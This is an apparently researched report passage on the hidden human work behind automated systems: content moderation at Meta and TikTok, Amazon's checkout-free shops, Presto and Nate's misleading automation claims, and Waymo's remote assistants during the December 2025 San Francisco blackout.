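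The change also shows how much of the human work depends on policy, since a company that decides to police less needs fewer reviewers, whatever its software can do. Meta said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, and it required more evidence before its software took a post down. By the first quarter of 2025 it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States but slightly more bullying and violent content on Facebook, the same trade-off between two kinds of error as in the worked example. Moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74 per cent during 2025, according to the Danish paper *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, which cites the organisation Digitalt Ansvar and attributes the fall to Meta's new policies.

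### Language models as reviewers

An older classifier needs thousands of new labels after a rule change. A language model can read the new rule. OpenAI described how in August 2023, using GPT-4:

1. Policy experts write the rule and label a small set of posts.
2. The model labels the same posts from the written rule alone.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask the model for its reasons.
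4. They rewrite the unclear parts of the rule and repeat.

OpenAI said that using GPT-4 for content moderation cut the time to put a new rule into practice from months to hours. GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators, but experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second result probably no longer reflects what they can do.

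In March, Meta (2026) reported that its new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said they also stopped about 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. In later tests, the AI made 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 per cent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report of June 2026. Meta chose the tests and published few details. An employee quoted in the same report said that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout has too little oversight.

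Gray and Suri expected shifting, ambiguous material to stay with people. In its announcement, Meta instead lists areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, among the work better suited to technology, and says its systems can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. Language models have at least one advantage here, because they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary text, which will often have included "unalive" before any reviewer reports it. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits but wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They gave no figures either.

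Models did worse in independent tests than in Meta's. Omar and colleagues ran the replacement test on hate speech in 2026 and no model passed, though some stronger ones have come out since. In 2025 Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million invented sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and the disagreements were larger for some groups than for others. A platform that changes its model may therefore change what users can say without changing its rules. Meta has already told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

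### The cuts at Meta and TikTok

In March 2026 Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years, switching to AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models were handling about half of the requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to human reviewers. For some types of content, the company planned to cut human review by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the first half of this shift to 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, dates it to 2026. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality. Contractors have lost jobs as a result.

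TikTok's cuts are easier to follow because the DSA makes platforms publish how many moderators they have. In October 2024 it reported 6,354 people moderating for the EU. Its August 2026 report gave 3,738, a fall of 41 per cent, according to Social Media Today. Over the first half of 2026 the number had actually risen by 64, but that was before a new round of cuts:

- In July TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore for the second year running, and media reported cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe too, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
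- In August it announced the closure of its office in Nashville, Tennessee, with the loss of 250 jobs, including moderators', as Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reports.
- The same month, The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the net loss there at about 300 jobs, after TikTok had created 320 new ones.

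AI doesn't account for all the layoffs of content moderators. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain and says the platforms moved some of the work elsewhere. Jobs that move to a cheaper country still need people. But software is clearly a large part of the cause. TikTok's automated removals worldwide rose from about seven times its other removals in 2025 to about thirty times in early 2026, and Meta itself says AI is replacing moderators.

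### What reviewing does to reviewers

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Selena Scola, who reviewed Facebook posts through a contractor in California, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement covering more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more.

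The Kenyan cases involve Sama, the firm whose Nairobi workers also labelled text for OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued it and Meta in 2022 over pay and conditions. The next year, 185 moderators sued over their dismissal when Sama stopped doing this work. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital assessed 144 of them and classed 81 per cent, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD. The 144 were volunteers in a lawsuit, so the share is weak evidence about moderators in general.

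The harm that graphic content can do to reviewers is a strong argument for automation. Meta includes repetitive reviews of such content among the tasks it wants software to take over, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs say one benefit would be sparing reviewers the worst material. If the work injures people and a model can do it equally well, it is hard to defend keeping people on it just to preserve their jobs, although those who lose the jobs also lose their income and often their access to counselling.

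How much automation protects reviewers from harm depends on which posts it removes from their queue. In the worked example, 108 reviewers share 3,500 violations a day, about 33 each. The better classifier, with a tenth of the false alarms, leaves a queue that 14 people can handle. That queue still contains all 3,500 violations, so each of the 14 sees about 250 a day. Far fewer people are exposed, but their job is much worse. Automation reduces reviewers' total exposure only when it removes violations without human review, and its mistakes then reach users with no one checking them first.

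### Mistakes and the right to challenge them

TikTok reported that reviewers confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the EU as correct in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. In the next half-year, its software made about 98 million of its 104 million removals there. If 2.4 per cent of those automated removals were wrong, the software wrongly removed about 13,000 uploads a day. PPC Land reports an "automation overturn rate" of 7.47 per cent for Meta in 2024.

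The reversal rate is much higher among decisions that users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. This is compatible with a low reversal rate across all removals. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal against 80 and the platform restores 24, it has reversed 30 per cent of the appealed removals and 2.4 per cent of all removals. Neither rate counts mistaken removals that nobody challenged.

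Outside bodies overturn platforms' decisions even more often. In the first half of 2025 they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it examined between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). Some of those were default rulings, which the centre makes when a platform does not hand over the disputed post. People who go this far usually have a good case, so these rates are better evidence of how well the platforms' own appeals work than of how accurate their first decisions are.

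A wrong decision can harm users beyond the loss of a post. In 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused some Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, banned them, and restored their accounts only after journalists raised their cases. The due process objection is that people judged by software should be able to learn why and respond. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has provisionally found that Meta does not give users a proper way to challenge its decisions, partly because its appeal forms did not let them add an explanation or evidence. This matters particularly when a decision depends on context. The footballer has information that the classifier and the reviewer lack, and he can give it to them only through an appeal.

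None of this shows that people would make fewer mistakes than automated systems. The Commission's 30 per cent includes decisions by reviewers, and Meta's contractors wrongly removed the Arabic post. The stronger complaint is about the evidence platforms provide. The DSA requires them to publish the error rate of their automated moderation, but they measure it themselves, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs have asked Meta to release its test results.

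### The work left for people

People still decide what a platform allows before anything is posted. A vague rule does more damage when a model applies it word for word to millions of posts than it did when reviewers could ask a supervisor. People also set the reference answers used to train and check the models. Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, and the company will collect fewer new decisions as it lets reviewers go. Checking a model against a small hand-labelled sample takes much less labour than reviewing the posts, so this work employs hundreds of specialists, while the review queue employed thousands of contractors.

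People still handle appeals partly because the law requires it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may not decide a user's complaint by automated means alone. Facebook told the European Commission that people handled all the notices of illegal content it received, about 654,000 in the first half of 2025. Meta says people will keep deciding the most serious matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

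Reviewing appeals is a modest amount of work. The 165 million appeals average about 226,000 a day across all platforms in the EU. At a minute each, they would fill about 470 eight-hour shifts a day, an eighth of the number of moderators TikTok alone still has in the EU. Harder cases take longer, and easier ways to appeal would bring more appeals, but the number would have to grow several times over to replace the jobs that have gone.

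The remaining area is languages with little data, where old failures were worst. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, partly because posts went to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. It now says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it gives no accuracy figures for any language.

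Better automated coverage of small languages would help, because platforms never hired enough moderators for them. TikTok had 634 French and 597 German moderators in the EU in 2024 but no Maltese or Irish experts, according to Euronews (2024). A model that reads some Maltese is better than having no one who does. But testing it in Maltese takes as many labelled posts as testing it in French, a few hundred, and TikTok would first have to hire someone who could label them.

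## Shops and restaurants sold as automatic

EU law requires TikTok to publish how many moderators it has, but no such rule covers shops without cashiers or drive-throughs that take orders by voice. Most of what is known about the people behind these systems therefore comes from leaks, interviews and legal documents. The three best-documented products are Amazon's checkout-free shops, Presto's drive-through ordering system and a shopping app called Nate. A US regulator found that Presto misled investors, and prosecutors allege that Nate's founder did too. Amazon disputes the reports about its shops.

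### How Just Walk Out makes a receipt

Amazon launched Just Walk Out in 2018. Shoppers take what they want and leave, and Amazon charges them without a checkout. Amazon (2023) described how the system works out who took what:

1. At the gate, the system links the shopper to a payment card and assigns a temporary code, which lasts for that visit only.
2. Ceiling cameras track where the shopper is and where their hands are.
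3. When a hand takes something from a shelf, software identifies the product and adds it to a virtual cart. If the shopper puts it back, the software removes it.
4. Weight sensors in the shelves help with small things that cameras see poorly, such as chewing gum and lipstick.
5. When the shopper leaves, the contents of the cart become the receipt.

Gérard Medioni, who led the research, compared the problem to driverless cars, where the basic case is easy but many rare cases are complex. His team trained the system on millions of computer-generated images and clips of shoppers to cover rare situations.

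In *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the inventors of Amazon's Just Walk Out system, describes three jobs that people do to support it. They label video to train the software, and they check a sample of visits to measure its accuracy, because it cannot audit itself. When the software's confidence in a decision falls below a threshold, a person may also check what happened. Kumar said that people review a very small percentage of the videos as part of producing receipts, but he would not give the number.

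### The figure of 700 in 1,000

Amazon's cashier-free stores needed as many as 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, according to an anonymous source who had worked on the technology. The Information reported the figure in 2023, and Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes that report. More than 1,000 workers in India trained the system and reviewed some of the sales. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which also summarises The Information's reporting, dates the figure to mid-2022 and gives Amazon's target as 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

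The claim spread widely in April 2024, after The Information reported that Amazon was removing the technology from its Fresh grocery shops. Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" and said that its staff did not watch live video to generate receipts. In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, said that staff viewed videos afterwards and that a team of far fewer than 1,000 helped in a small percentage of cases.

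These replies don't quite answer the report. Someone who checks a recording after the shopper has left isn't watching live, but still helps produce the receipt. When Del Rey asked about the figure of 700, Kumar said it "sounds high" but didn't offer another number. He said Amazon had labelled a large share of early visits to its bigger shops to train the software, not to produce receipts.

A visit with several doubtful items may need several reviews, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could mean that people checked fewer than 700 sales. If each reviewed visit needed two reviews, people checked 35 per cent of visits. Amazon has not published its records, which would show the actual share. The reported target was 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, so if the report is right, Amazon expected to go on needing some people.

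### What became of the technology

In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh shops and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. It replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen. Kumar told Del Rey that the cost of Just Walk Out grows with floor area, while the cost of carts grows with the number of shoppers. People doing a big weekly shop also wanted to see a running total.

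An Amazon spokesman gave another reason, which is more relevant to the last mile. Amazon was changing the layout of the Fresh shops and the products they sold, so Just Walk Out would have needed significant retraining, and the carts would have needed less. This is drift caused by the shop itself, and a large grocery that keeps rearranging its shelves will cause more of it than a stadium kiosk with a short menu. The Dash Cart also moved some of the work to shoppers, who scan or enter items as they go. Nardi and Ekbia's concept of heteromation includes this kind of unpaid work.

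In January 2026 Amazon announced it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and turn some of them into Whole Foods shops. It said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them. It did not blame the checkout technology, which it still sells to other businesses. More than 85 shops outside Amazon used the technology in 2023, and more than 140 did in April 2024. Amazon later put the number at more than 375 in *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*. Another shop using it opened at a technical college in Washington state in September 2026, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026).

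It is harder to tell whether the amount of human work has shrunk. Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement had fallen as the software became more accurate, and that Amazon could not have opened so many shops at once otherwise. Later in 2024 Amazon introduced a model that analyses all the sensor data together instead of in sequence. But the number of outside shops has grown about 2.7-fold since April 2024, so if sales per shop stayed the same, total reviewing in those shops shrank only if the review rate fell by more than 60 per cent.

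The growth doesn't show that this happened, because reviewing is cheap. If a review takes two minutes and the worker costs $3 an hour, even 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would add only seven cents to the cost of each sale, which a stadium kiosk could afford indefinitely. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes the company's newer video model as a way to reach "near-human-level accuracy", so Amazon still treats human accuracy as the standard to match.

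### Presto: a finding

Presto Automation, a California company, sold tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021 it began offering Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and in September 2022 it went public. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened next in an order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). The order was a settlement, so Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

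Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another firm, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings described it as "our technology". Presto then began installing its own system, which worked like this:

1. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text.
2. A worker elsewhere, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. The system turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

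Presto's system could not process an order unless a person entered it. Yet in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

Presto also reported that more than 95 per cent of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on 5 orders out of 100 and workers overseas entered all 100, Presto's "non-intervention" rate would still be 95 per cent. By December 2023, the average non-intervention rate across restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85 per cent.

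Executives knew about the problem. In January 2023, one of them objected that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that AI was doing "NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the speech, but people did the part that Presto claimed to have eliminated.

In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants. Workers entered about 70 per cent of the orders there, down from 100 per cent with the original version. After learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto corrected its account in stages. In October it disclosed the off-site workers, and in November it reported that more than 70 per cent of orders needed them. It did not explain until December that the 70 per cent applied to the few test sites and that workers entered every order at most of the others.

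Presto (2025) announced that investors led by Remus Capital had bought its assets and would run a private company called Presto Phoenix. In 2024 Presto had introduced a version of its ordering software called Pure AI, which passes orders it can't handle straight to restaurant staff. Presto expected this to reduce delays and the need for staff to step in. The people who finish those orders are now employees whom diners can meet at the window, so the work no longer counts as ghost work, whether or not there is less of it.

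### Nate: an allegation

Nate's app let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. The company told investors that AI chose the right size, filled in the payment and delivery details and confirmed the purchase. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Information had reported in 2022 that people were doing the work (Fortune, 2025).

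The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, summarised the indictment. It alleges that:

- Saniger told investors that the app was fully automated apart from certain "edge cases", when its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent"
- hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines, known as "purchasing assistants", completed the purchases by hand
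- Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate, and told staff that the figures were a trade secret
- he raised more than $40 million, partly on the strength of these claims.

Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the indictment, the technology could never complete purchases consistently. As the 2021 holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers write simpler bots to make some of the purchases. Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a civil case at the same time.

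### How to tell what the people are for

A company may use people while its system learns, keep them permanently because errors are costly, or use them instead of a system. Customers can't tell which, because the receipt looks the same in each case. An investigator with access to the company's records could check how the share of cases the system refers to people changes over time, how the amount of human work grows with sales, and what the company pays the workers to do.

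| | Referral rate over time | Hours if sales grow tenfold | What the workers are paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People help while the system learns | Falls, and may rise again after drift | Change little | Labelling recordings |
| People check because errors are costly | Levels off above zero | Grow about tenfold | Checking doubtful cases, often against the clock |
| People work instead of a system | Stays near 100% | Grow about tenfold | Completing orders or purchases |

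Suppose a chain of shops makes 10,000 sales a day. Each day its workers label 2,000 recordings for training and check 3 per cent of receipts, or 300. If sales rise to 100,000 a day, 2,000 recordings may still be enough for training, but the workers now have 3,000 receipts to check. Human tasks grow from 2,300 to 5,000 a day, entirely because of checking. If people did the whole job, the number would grow from 10,000 to 100,000.

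If the allegations are true, Nate used people instead of a system to complete almost all purchases. Presto's original version was similar, since people entered every order, but that share fell to 70 per cent in later tests, which suggests the system was learning. Amazon describes heavy labelling at the start and permanent checks of doubtful receipts. This is plausible, but it rests on the word of Amazon's executives, because the company hasn't published a referral rate for any year.

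A falling referral rate can also mislead, since a company can lower it by accepting more of its software's decisions without human review. An investigator would therefore need the error rate for the same period.

A company's stated intentions are weaker evidence than any of these records. Almost any company that uses people instead of software can say that its software is still learning, and for some, such as the makers of the scheduling assistant Julie Desk, this has been at least partly true. According to Scientific American, human trainers at X.ai, a rival scheduling assistant, were reviewing almost all incoming emails in 2016. Irina Raicu, director of an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the magazine that some companies seem to regard the hidden people as an interim step. How long this interim lasts depends partly on whether hiding them is profitable.

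### Why companies hide the workers

The best-documented reason for presenting human work as automatic is to attract money from investors. A software company can handle ten times as many orders at little extra cost, whereas Presto's original version would have needed about ten times as many workers. An analyst who covered Presto's shares didn't know how many orders involved people until November 2023, and would have considered this when rating them. The SEC used this as evidence that the false statements mattered. Nate's alleged deception was also aimed at investors.

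Keeping customers' trust is a second motive, though the evidence for it is thinner. Many shoppers would dislike having a stranger watch them shop, which may explain why Amazon so firmly denied that people watched them live. Restaurants that pay for automation want to know how much of the work is automated. In October 2022 a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system.

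Labour law could also be a motive for hiding workers, because a company that presents its service as software attracts fewer questions about whether its workers are employees and what it owes them. The Presto order and the Nate charges contain no evidence of this. Both companies used workers abroad, where the US minimum wage doesn't apply, so they didn't need to hide the workers to avoid paying it.

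Companies also have a reasonable case for not disclosing the work people do. They routinely outsource work without telling customers, and few people expect a bank to name the firm that answers its phones. A diner who gets the right burger may not care who typed the order, and workers may not want customers to know who they are. The share of work the software passes to people is also commercially sensitive, since a rival could use it to judge how good the software is.

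These arguments justify withholding details, but not giving a false impression of who does the work. When the work involves video, privacy is even a reason for disclosure, because shoppers who believe that only software will see the recording can't object to a person seeing it. Amazon could tell shoppers that staff may view recordings of some visits without naming anyone or saying how often this happens.

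### What the law requires

Presto broke US securities law because of what it told investors. The law has no general rule that companies must disclose the people behind their software, but the Securities Act forbids anyone selling securities from obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. Negligence is enough, so the SEC did not have to show that Presto meant to deceive anyone. Prosecutors in the Nate case do have to prove intent, because the case is one of criminal fraud.

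The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its regular reports and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. It ordered the company to stop breaking the rules but, after considering its poor finances, did not fine it. Lawyers call such exaggerated claims "AI washing". DLA Piper's *SEC settlement highlights continued enforcement focus on AI washing* (2025) treats the order as a warning to public companies. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* quotes the executives' messages, which would have made it hard for Presto to argue that nobody had noticed.

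Presto's December 2023 correction is a reasonable model for an honest claim about automation. The company gave the share of orders that needed people, specified the product version and restaurants the figure covered, and explained that "intervention" had referred only to restaurant staff. But Presto addressed the correction to investors, whom securities law protects, and that law gave drive-through customers no right to the same information.

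## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

Passengers in driverless taxis have no right to such figures either. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often people help their vehicles remotely. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They did explain what the helpers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared them to the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

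The most detailed figures come from Waymo, a sister company of Google and the leading driverless taxi operator in the United States. In February Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time.

### What a remote assistant does

Suppose a removal van blocks most of a narrow street, and the car's software can't settle whether to wait or go round it:

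1. The car slows or stops and sends a request, with its camera views, to Waymo's pool of assistants.
2. The request goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant answers a question, such as whether the van is parked, or proposes a path around it.
4. The car's software checks the answer against what its sensors detect, then follows the path, delays or rejects it.
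5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for the next request, usually from a different car.

Remote assistance takes seconds on average, according to Waymo's letter to a senator, and the software resolves most requests itself before anybody answers. Some requests are not about traffic, such as whether the cabin is dirty. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. In one of its videos, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride through it.

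Delay matters much more when a person drives a car remotely than when they only advise it. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Someone steering from the Philippines would see the street a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 miles an hour, the car would travel nearly seven metres in that half second. Advice can safely be half a second old if the car does its own steering and braking.

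### Who can take control

Half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The American half includes a senior team that handles collisions and talks to the police. Assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets the senior team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but has used it only in training.

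Tesla, which has run a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, lets its remote staff drive the cars as a last resort. Staff in Austin and Palo Alto can take over a car that is almost stationary and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Tesla's letter, this avoids waiting for someone to reach the car. Waymo's cars sometimes need someone to move them in person. At a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

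The evidence on Chinese companies is second-hand. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 operators on duty in February instead of 70.

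### How often the cars need help

The fullest disclosure about remote assistance came from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In November 2023 it said that its cars sent a request for help every four to five miles, that assistants were connected for 2 to 4 per cent of the time the cars were on the road, and that there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times had reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers of all kinds per car. Cruise no longer runs taxis. California suspended its permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

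Waymo's February figures work out at about 43 cars per assistant on duty. That is more than twice Cruise's ratio, but the companies may have counted differently. Waymo's software probably handles the vast majority of situations alone, as Human Progress argues from this ratio, but the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. If Waymo's cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, they would send about 5,300 requests an hour, and 70 people could answer them all by spending 47 seconds on each. Waymo's cars probably request help less often than Cruise's did, since demand is uneven and assistants need some slack, but the published numbers aren't enough to prove it.

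Waymo told Markey that it had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time, but it gave no rate for any year. Requests per ride may have fallen more slowly, since driving more empty miles for each ride can lower requests per mile without lowering requests per ride. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger.

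### Staffing for an ordinary hour and a bad one

Staff numbers depend on the worst hour as well as the average one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 cars sends a request once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds. The 1,500 requests an hour would keep 12.5 people busy. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights and each car sends ten requests an hour, the 30,000 requests would need 250 people.

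If only 70 people are on duty, they can answer 8,400 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about every 21 minutes. A car drives for about five and a half minutes between requests, so it spends about 15 of those 21 minutes waiting for an assistant, possibly at a junction with traffic behind it.

A power cut usually affects one city, but requests from that city's cars could occupy almost all the assistants on shift worldwide. If 829 cars each sent ten requests an hour, they would occupy 69 people. A company can keep spare staff for such times, take cars off the road, or change the software so that it sends fewer requests. Zoox, a taxi company owned by Amazon, says it reduces the number of cars available or brings in more staff when its assistants are overloaded.

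### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the software sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days.

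Waymo (2026) later told California's taxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, that traffic lights began failing around noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for ordinary reasons such as congestion. In over 96 per cent of the stops the car drove on by itself, and people fetched the other cars.

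The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 cars stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars. It also reports that people had to fetch at least 63 cars.

The people answering Waymo's hotline were overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in about five hours. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters sent to the substation where the power cut began had to move another Waymo.

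Stalled cars also block each other. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a management failure, because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. If marking an area on a map can replace many of the confirmations, remote assistants probably weren't judging those junctions much better than the software was. Much of the extra work that evening came from caution, which Waymo could reduce by trusting its software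 more.

The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, had different causes. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Some stopped in the road with flat batteries, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A fix for dark traffic lights doesn't help with crowds, and Gray and Suri would expect fixing one surprise not to prevent the next.

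### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out while children get on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. In December 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was investigating how the cars behaved around stopped buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. That month Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, which meant installing an update.

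The rule is short, written down and nearly the same everywhere, so the software's failure wasn't one of context-dependent judgement. Gray and Suri's argument would class the task as easy to automate.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that one Waymo mistakenly passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Markey's office uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One case can't establish whether assistants are usually right, but it shows that asking a person isn't automatically safer, particularly if the software gives the person's answer more weight than its own sensor data.

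### New cities and bad weather

When Waymo enters a new city, it repeats work it has finished elsewhere. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company would start there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Waymo later removes the drivers, and Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it was preparing to do so in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. The amount of this work therefore depends on how many cities Waymo opens each year, and the work would end if the company stopped expanding.

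The finished service also does not cover everything a taxi driver does. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) rules out driverless operation in California when snow or ice is widespread on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, also barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in 15 US cities keep encountering situations they have no set response for. Restrictions like these can make the referral rate look better than it is because they exclude the hardest trips.

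### Work that better driving would not remove

A taxi driver does more than drive, and Waymo has split the rest of the job among other people. It employs or contracts mechanics, electricians, security guards, cleaners and crews who fetch stranded cars. Others label driving footage, as for any driverless car. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces in back seats. Most of these jobs aren't ghost work, because passengers don't assume that software does them. The remote assistants are the clearest example, because the public knew little about them, according to Markey's office, even though Waymo had described their work in 2024.

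Some of this work would remain even if the software never made a driving mistake:

- **Passengers.** People fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) tells of a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. Waymo's support staff contact passengers when a trip is interrupted and can arrange another car.
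- **Police and firefighters.** They need someone to talk to when a car is in the way, and the blackout showed how badly things go when nobody answers.
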